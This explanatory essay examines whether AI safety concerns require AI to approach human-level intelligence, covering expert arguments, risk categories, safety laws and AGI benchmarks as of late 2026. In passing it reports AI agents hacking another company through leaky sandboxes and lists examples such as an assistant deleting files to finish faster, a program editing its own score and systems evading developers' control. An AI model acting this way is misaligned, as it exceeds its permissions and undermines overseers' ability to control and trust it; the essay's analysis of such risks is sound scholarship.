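# Does AI safety depend on AI being close to human-level intelligence?

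## The argument that AI is too limited to be a serious danger

AI safety is work to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. The harms range from faulty medical software to human extinction, and most of the public argument is about the most extreme ones. A common reply to people who worry about those is that AI is still much less intelligent than humans and will stay so for a long time, so nobody needs to worry yet. Many defenders of AI safety answer that their case never depended on AI matching human intelligence.

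The best-known person to make this argument is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the neural network method behind present AI. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that an AI takeover belongs to science fiction (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He had given a technical reason in a Paris lecture a few weeks earlier, when he said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). In Seoul he added that they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict what actions will lead to (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). Jensen Huang, who runs the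 chipmaker Nvidia, has made a similar point about what he calls "god AI", saying that no researcher has any reasonable ability to create it (TechRadar, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang slams doomsday AI hype*).

Expert authority does not settle the matter. LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and both of them are deeply concerned about AI's risks, as Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, points out. It helps to set the reply out as an argument:

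1. AI can cause a catastrophe only if it is human-level or better, meaning that it at least matches people across most cognitive tasks.
2. Human-level AI is far off.
3. A danger that far off does not call for action now.

So there is no reason for concern now.

Few people defend all of this in such a simple form. LeCun, for example, also expects AI to develop gradually, and he thinks that with proper safety standards it will be safer to build than a jet aircraft. But the simple form makes it easier to see steps that people usually leave unstated. In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield listed conditions for disaster, which Scientific American later quoted. Researchers would have to build human-equivalent AI, the AI would have to understand its own workings and improve itself into something superintelligent, that system would have to start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to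 pull the plug. Winfield concluded that the risk was improbable. By starting from human-equivalent AI, he assumed that there was no other route to disaster.

The argument is roughly valid. If only human-level AI can cause a catastrophe, and human-level AI is far off, then any AI catastrophe is far off too. The conclusion then follows from the claim about distant dangers, though it is slightly broader than the premises, which cover catastrophes but not smaller harms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world or will be any time soon. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also insists that AI is already causing harm.

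### Rejecting one premise at a time

The argument needs all three premises, so a critic can defeat it by rejecting just one. This would not show that the conclusion is false, because there might be another good reason not to worry. The critic would still have to argue separately that AI is a serious danger.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that AI could be catastrophic without reaching human level, because expertise in a single dangerous field is enough. A hostile expert who wants a new biological weapon needs a model that is good at biology, and it doesn't have to be good at anything else. If that is right, someone could believe that AGI (artificial general intelligence, used here to mean human-level AI) is fifty years away and still worry about a catastrophe sooner. It would still be necessary to show that such a model exists or soon will, that it gives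 the expert something other tools do not, and that the resulting harm would be very large.

Other critics think that human-level AI may be near. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, which makes little sense unless very capable systems could arrive within that time. But their early arrival would not establish the danger, because the first premise is only that human-level ability is necessary for catastrophe, not that it is sufficient. Marcus expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, but complains that he has never seen a sophisticated account of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would go on to annihilate humanity.

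Even people who expect a long wait for superhuman AI can dispute the claim about distant dangers. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, once compared worry about superhuman AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a long-term risk can still be cause for immediate concern. Critics who take this view must also show that useful work is possible this early. The sceptical column in Scientific American argued instead that slow progress leaves time to build in checks at each stage. It quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, asking whether people would not notice the trouble and turn the computers off. This argument also appears on its own in the popular press. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical study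 of three common objections, calls it *Checkpoints for Intervention*.

### The basic terms

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words to mean different things. The table lists the meanings that matter for the argument, with an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | A system for one task or one domain | Stockfish, a chess program |
| General-purpose model | A model usable for many tasks, whether or not it is human-level | The language models behind ChatGPT |
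| Human-level AI (AGI) | AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks | A hypothetical system that could learn almost any office job about as well as a trained person |
| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field | A hypothetical system that outdoes leading physicists, generals and novelists at their own work |
| Timeline | An estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive, best given as a probability distribution | "A 10 per cent chance by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2045" (invented figures) |
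| Catastrophic risk | The risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover | An engineered pandemic that kills tens of millions, after which societies rebuild |
| Existential risk | The risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential | A pandemic with no survivors, or a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow |

"Human-level" is the loosest of these. The glossary in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, gives it two senses. In the weak sense, a general-purpose system performs as well as an average human. In the full sense, it does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. Two people who agree on every fact about present systems can therefore disagree about whether AGI is near, because one means average human performance and the other means expert performance.

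### Four meanings of "close to human-level"

The claim that AI is nowhere near human-level may be about how capable a system is at some task compared with people, how broad its abilities are, how soon human-level AI will arrive, or how sure anyone can be of that date. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Capability and breadth are the easiest to distinguish, because Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind have drawn up a grid that ranks a system's performance along one side, from no AI to better than every human, and its generality along the other. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, gives some of the thresholds. A "Competent" general system performs at the level of the median skilled adult across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso"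 one at the 99th. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold under "Superhuman Narrow AI" and no system under superhuman general AI.

That combination of extreme skill and narrow range is old. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The researchers also see a clear trend towards more general systems, so the specialist systems of the past are a poor guide to future ones. Breadth is also a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris's team for sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general" and proposed five levels instead.

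In February 2023 LeCun wrote, in a post that Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces, that AI would have to reach the level of a cat and a dog before that of a human, that it was nowhere near this, and that something big was still missing. This describes a gap in ability, but the second premise requires a gap in years, and a missing idea may take forty years to find or only a few months. LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, is developing a type of model that he presents as a more promising route to machines that understand the physical world. So even if he is right about language models, it follows only that human-level AI will require some other technology, and how long that will take to develop remains an open question.

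The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) advised equal scepticism towards confident claims that high-level machine intelligence is coming soon and that it is very far away, because the date depends on breakthroughs in algorithms that nobody can predict well. Some forecasters have been confident anyway. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives its estimate in its title, and a reader who accepts that number holds the second premise in a strong form.

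Most people who say that human-level AI is "far off" probably mean that it is likely, not certain, to be far off. Someone who thinks it 80 per cent likely that human-level AI is more than thirty years away can truthfully say this, but also believes there is a one-in-five chance that it will come sooner. The premise about distant dangers does not apply to that possibility. To conclude that there is "no reason for concern", this person needs either much more confidence that human-level AI is far off or a separate reason to disregard a one-in-five chance.

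### Skill, breadth and power over the world

None of the four questions is about what a system can change, either directly or through people who act on its output. This power is only loosely related to a system's skill and breadth, as three kinds of system show.

A chess program is skilled at chess and can do almost nothing else. AlphaZero, which DeepMind revealed in 2017, learned chess in less than 24 hours without studying any human games, and then decisively beat Stockfish. In a thought experiment from the paper that forecasts a low chance of AGI by 2043, all the world's grandmasters work together on one move a day, and AlphaZero still wins a hundred games before they win one. But AlphaZero only outputs chess moves, so however strong it became, it could not affect anything beyond the board unless somebody connected it to something else.

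Evo 2, a model that analyses and generates DNA sequences, is harder to classify as narrow or general. It handles long stretches of genetic code that no biologist could read or compose unaided, but it cannot plan a holiday or draft a contract, and most people would call it narrow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, classes it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this kind to many problems about biological molecules. Either way, a sequence it generates has no physical effect until someone with a laboratory makes the molecule, so the danger depends heavily on who that person is and what else they need.

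A chatbot that can operate a computer has broad but uneven skills. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described leading systems as "jagged", meaning excellent at some difficult tasks and unreliable at some that look simple. The changes such a system can make depend on the accounts, files and networks it can reach. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was running hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without a human directing the attack. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. His reasons were that the agents were doing what people had asked and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. This explanation attributes the incidents to the agents' access and the people overseeing them, and either can go wrong even when a system is less capable than a human.

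### Four kinds of risk

The claim that only human-level AI can be catastrophic also looks different depending on how the harm comes about.

- Misuse is deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm.
- An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.
- Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them.
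- Structural risk is the risk that AI changes people's circumstances and incentives in ways that lead to harm, even if nobody misuses a system and no system fails.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risks to the two existing categories of AI risk, misuse and accidents. Its main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easy to track hidden missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, which could lead to a war that might not involve AI.

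An accident can also have a structural cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared jerky stops would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Making the car more intelligent would not have removed these pressures.

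The premise is strongest for loss of control, although two definitions of the term do not specify a level of intelligence. Bengio and colleagues define it as systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Transformer rejects the premise for biological weapons but grants that loss of control relies on AGI.

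Many sceptics doubt that AI will turn against humanity on its own but accept that people could use it to do serious harm. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely, but massive death from the misuse of lesser AI a real possibility. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* grants that AI could help design deadly viruses, but adds that the risk exists without AI and that the same tools could produce vaccines. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* lists autonomous weapons and easier weapon design among the ways people might use AI to end humanity, but argues that a language model cannot itself decide to do so because it has no mind. A machine's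 lack of a mind or goals of its own is a reason to doubt that it will rebel, but it does not protect against misuse, because the person using the machine supplies the intention.

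## What counts as AI safety in research, law and company policy

Researchers, lawmakers and AI companies have each written their own definitions of AI safety, and very few of them mention human-level AI. This weakens the objection that, although people could misuse limited systems, "AI safety" refers to a different field, concerned with machines at least as clever as people. If that objection were right, anyone who thought such machines were distant could fairly set the whole field aside.

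### Two conceptions of the field

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the "Safety Conception", which counts research as AI safety if and only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI systems. Work on biased hiring software and work on engineered pandemics both qualify. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence for these systems. It excludes ethical research on AI that is not mainly about harm, such as a study of whether a government may legitimately let an algorithm decide benefit claims. That study is mainly about legitimacy.

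The rival Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers profess the first conception but work by the Catastrophic one. They rely on a distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which actually governs how they use a word.

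Their evidence is a set of quotations. Wikipedia's article on AI safety starts with preventing harm in general, then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks. In 2021, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks" in their definition of machine learning safety. In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the AI safety community from outside, reported that its members are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, begins a well-known introduction to AI safety with agents "much more intelligent than humans". Sam Bowman's 2022 guide to the field uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably.

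Harding and Kirk-Giannini picked these examples to make a case, so the examples show that the narrower usage is common among prominent people and organisations, but not how common it is overall. Ngo and Bowman tie the field to AI at or above human level, but the others mention only catastrophe or the long term. A future biology model that helped a terrorist would fit these other descriptions without being human-level at anything else. So even the Catastrophic Conception includes the sceptic's premise only if someone adds that the future systems must match or outdo people.

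Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad conception partly because it better explains why the existing research belongs together. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on present models, and its main methods apply to small and large harms alike. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is as useful for finding a prejudice as for finding a dangerous plan. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text they learned from contained both.

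The other reasons are practical. If only future catastrophes count, a study of a present system counts as safety work only if its lessons will carry over to future systems. Two teams could run the same experiment, and only the team that already believed in the future danger would present it as safety work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping. They also worry that companies could talk at length about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. For similar reasons, they reject a third view, the Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. That view would exclude theoretical work, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power.

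The practical argument is weaker than it looks because part of it is true by construction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent, and such a community could hardly do better by adding a restriction. Real funders have to guess how much harm a project would prevent, and they may well prefer work on harms they can already count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to a related worry, that work on catastrophes would lose priority, by saying it would lose only its *automatic* priority. They suspect it would not prove to have more merit than other work, but that is a judgement about how large the risks are, which a definition can't settle.

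### What safety researchers publish

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews research papers on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic literature, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning, a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected to some stage of a system's life, from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers this way, and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, because a keyword search of indexed journals misses work published elsewhere.

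They then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive, or applied only to one very specific use. That left 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The table lists the types from most to least common, with invented examples.

| Type of risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Errors or oddities in the data mislead the system | A camera fails to recognise a stop sign under snow |
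| Lack of monitoring | People cannot see what the system is doing or why | A hospital cannot tell why a program marked a patient as low-risk |
| System misspecification | The designers misunderstand or misstate what the system is for | A retailer's program maximises clicks when the firm wanted satisfied customers |
| Lack of control enforcement | The system's goals do not match what people want, and nothing makes it comply | An assistant deletes files to finish a task faster |
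| Unsafe exploration | A system that learns by trial and error does damage while trying things out | A robot arm tests a movement and hits someone |
| Adversarial attack | Somebody designs inputs or training data to make the system fail | A sticker makes a car misread a speed limit |
| Non-stationary distributions | The world changes after training | A fraud detector misses a new kind of fraud |
| Undesirable behaviour | The system resists correction, changes its own code or tampers with its reward signal | A program edits its own score |

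The few papers that discuss existential risk directly are in the last and smallest group. Nothing in the first group depends on how close AI is to human intelligence. But the table does not cleanly separate present problems from future ones. For example, research on goals that fail to match human preferences appears under lack of control enforcement, and much of it is relevant to both today's chatbots and hypothetical superintelligence.

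Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge most of their review's limits. They ran their search on 1 November 2023, so the review misses three years of very fast growth. They concentrated on peer-reviewed work, although a lot of AI safety research first appears as preprints or company reports. They also left out the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people worried about catastrophe do much of their writing. Their search terms probably affected the results too. "Robust" is an ordinary word in statistics and engineering for methods that cope with bad data, so searching for it was likely to turn up many papers about noise.

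For these reasons the review cannot show what share of all AI safety work is about catastrophe, but it does show that a large body of research on safe AI doesn't rely on assumptions about human-level systems. This refutes the idea that safety work necessarily involves existential threats. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think this idea may keep out researchers who come to safety from other directions, and may turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. They add that existential risk still deserves research.

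### What a broad definition may lose

There is a reasonable case for separating existential risk from other AI safety problems. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and engineers then fixed what had failed, a method that works only if people can try again after a failure. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. If one field covers both extinction and faulty credit scoring, researchers might choose methods that suit credit scoring, and funders might then support whatever work shows results soonest.

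The remedies can differ as well. Removing biased and toxic material from training data is a sensible response to some present harms, but on some accounts of existential risk it would achieve nothing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves accept that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. The Centre for Future Generations defended Britain's decision to hold an international summit on the most advanced AI, arguing that these systems have unique qualities that justify separate attention, although policymakers should not neglect more traditional AI.

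This is a good argument for having specialists in catastrophic risk, with their own methods and funding, but a much weaker one for reserving the term "AI safety" for their work. Oncology is a distinct part of medicine, but a broken leg is still a medical problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would go further and object to any separate discipline for existential risk, but their evidence of overlap does not address the point about having only one chance.

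What makes the specialism distinct, in any case, is how large and how permanent the harm would be, whatever kind of system caused it.

### How governments define the danger

Governments have had to be more exact than researchers, because companies need to know which models a law covers. The best-known international text is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), a non-binding political statement agreed in November 2023 by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. It identifies particular safety risks in highly capable general-purpose models and in "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". In both cases the test is whether a system's capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The declaration compares systems with other AI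 systems and does not mention human-level AI. It expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also calls for work on fairness, bias and privacy.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, uses a similar measure. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because it includes effects on fundamental rights, this definition covers considerably more than catastrophes. "High-impact" again means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

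Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

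California's law is closer to the Catastrophic Conception. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

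- by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The comparisons with humans in this definition do not require a model to have human-level intelligence in general. "Expert-level" sets a human standard, but only for weapons, and a model could meet it while being very bad at other tasks, such as running a shop. The reference to crimes a human might commit describes the act and sets no condition on the model's intelligence. The definition also sets no level of ability for evading control. The law excludes information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form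 from a source other than an AI model of this type, so a model that only repeats a textbook does not create a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

The law's definition of a frontier model does depend on generality. The model must be "designed for generality of output", adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 operations. A specialised protein-design program would fall outside this definition however dangerous it was, although the wording agreed at Bletchley could include it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive, and the 2025 law has much the same gap. The legislature acknowledged part of this gap when it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future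 and may need further legislation. The single-incident test also leaves out harm that builds up gradually, which Kasirzadeh has described as another route to existential catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act follows California closely. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the definition in the amended text from the New York State Senate uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and essentially the same three ways of causing harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, adopted some of California's key definitions.

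The California law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law, which adds independent audits, also starts at the beginning of that year, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These laws could change. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but at the end of November 2026 the main federal attempts to override those laws still did not include a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A bill called the FRONTIER Act would limit what states can require on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors wants to let stricter state laws stand. Meanwhile, California published recommendations on 18 November for further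 safety legislation, including safety and security standards, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

### Where companies set their thresholds

California's law also gives legal weight to companies' own definitions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The company chooses its own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the framework must describe them.

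Companies wrote such frameworks before the law required them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. For cybersecurity, one way to reach that level is to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and neither test depends on what else the model can do.

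The thresholds for self-improvement come nearest to human-level AI. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if its effect is like giving every researcher at the company a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the "Critical" level includes fully automated AI research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a comparable level for a model that could do all the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. These levels compare models with people in only one profession, so a model could reach them and still be unable to drive a car or manage a building site. But research draws on many different skills, and automated research could speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Someone who thinks human-level AI is very far off will therefore probably expect the highest of these thresholds to stay out of reach for a long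 time too, but has no such reason to dismiss the thresholds for biology and cyberattack.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics accept that catastrophe may be a proper subject for research but think that talking about it does damage now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Four AI researchers gave the fullest reason in Noema. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. So if extinction from AI becomes a global priority, other problems must get less attention, such as surveillance, biased decisions or the effect of AI on workers.

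One version of this charge is about public opinion and can be tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

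The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group of the third study considered more likely than existential ones. In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and the third and largest study found no such drop.

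These are good experiments on a narrow question. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage, and they were members of the public, not legislators or heads of research funds. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The public may not be very interested in extinction in the first place. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about more immediate subjects such as jobs, relationships and mental health.

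There are arguments about the effect on institutions, but no comparable experiment. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and colleagues examine the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. They divide it into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future systems. For each one, they consider whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose enormously, for example, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Technology executives were influential long before existential risk entered policy debates, and executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually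 played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction and some real trade-offs are possible. They are not all neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They pointed out that in 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The following year California enacted SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, as the critics would have predicted. But New York has also legislated on present harms. In 2025 it began to enforce a law that requires operators of AI companions to try to detect signs of suicidal thoughts in users, and in October 2026 Governor Hochul signed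 another to protect minors from manipulative chatbots. Work on frontier models does not seem to have crowded out much work on present harms in New York, although nobody can know what legislators would otherwise have done with the time.

The researchers in Noema make a more specific version of the complaint, which is harder to answer. They argue that a rule designed for one danger can make another worse. Restricting the open release of models, for example, might make sense as a way to stop an AI from spreading beyond human control, but it could also reduce transparency and help a few companies keep a monopoly. Governments will have to deal with such conflicts rule by rule. But the conflicts do not imply that only human-level AI can be catastrophic, and the researchers do not believe this. They warn that accidents that kill millions, for instance through AI in a nuclear strike system, are more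 likely with flawed systems of limited intelligence than with a superintelligent one.

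## How close AI is to human-level intelligence in late 2026

Whether human-level AI is far off depends largely on what counts as human-level. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, company president Greg Brockman said that people might later date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about that time, and perhaps to that model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Within two weeks, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*).

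Their organisations define AGI differently. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind defines it as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests machine reasoning, defines it as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Researchers have built tests that roughly match each definition, and the same model can do very well on one test and badly on another.

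### The range of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, using tasks like those in human intelligence tests. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

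| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
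| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, or answer a history question without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which means that neither could carry what it learned in one session into the next. Developers work around this by feeding a model very long documents or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

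GPT-5's total of 57 per cent does not help to predict when AI will reach AGI, because the missing points might be much harder to gain than the earlier ones. The total also depends on the choice of equal weights. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system could score nine points for speed while being unable to remember anything new, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and his co-authors largely agree. They warn that an AI with a total of 90 and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

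Another problem is that the definition doesn't specify whether answering prompts well is enough, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. A model might pass every test in the table and still be unable to carry out a long project alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored no model later than GPT-5, so their figures are more than a year old. Newer models would probably score higher, but the memory problem remains. In April 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still listed memory and continuous learning among the problems researchers had to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

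### Paid work

Applying OpenAI's definition requires a test of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from 240 real projects, most of them samples of past work that the researchers bought from freelancers. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each comes with a client's written brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

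In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. GPT-5, which scored 57 points in the table above, had a rate of 1.7 per cent. Many of the failures were mundane, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, particularly when that meant looking at a building design or playing through a game.

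Scores have since risen fast. About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent, The Decoder reported. The newest results, from a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are 41.3 per cent for that model, 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1, released only ten weeks before Fable 5.2, scored 17.9 per cent.

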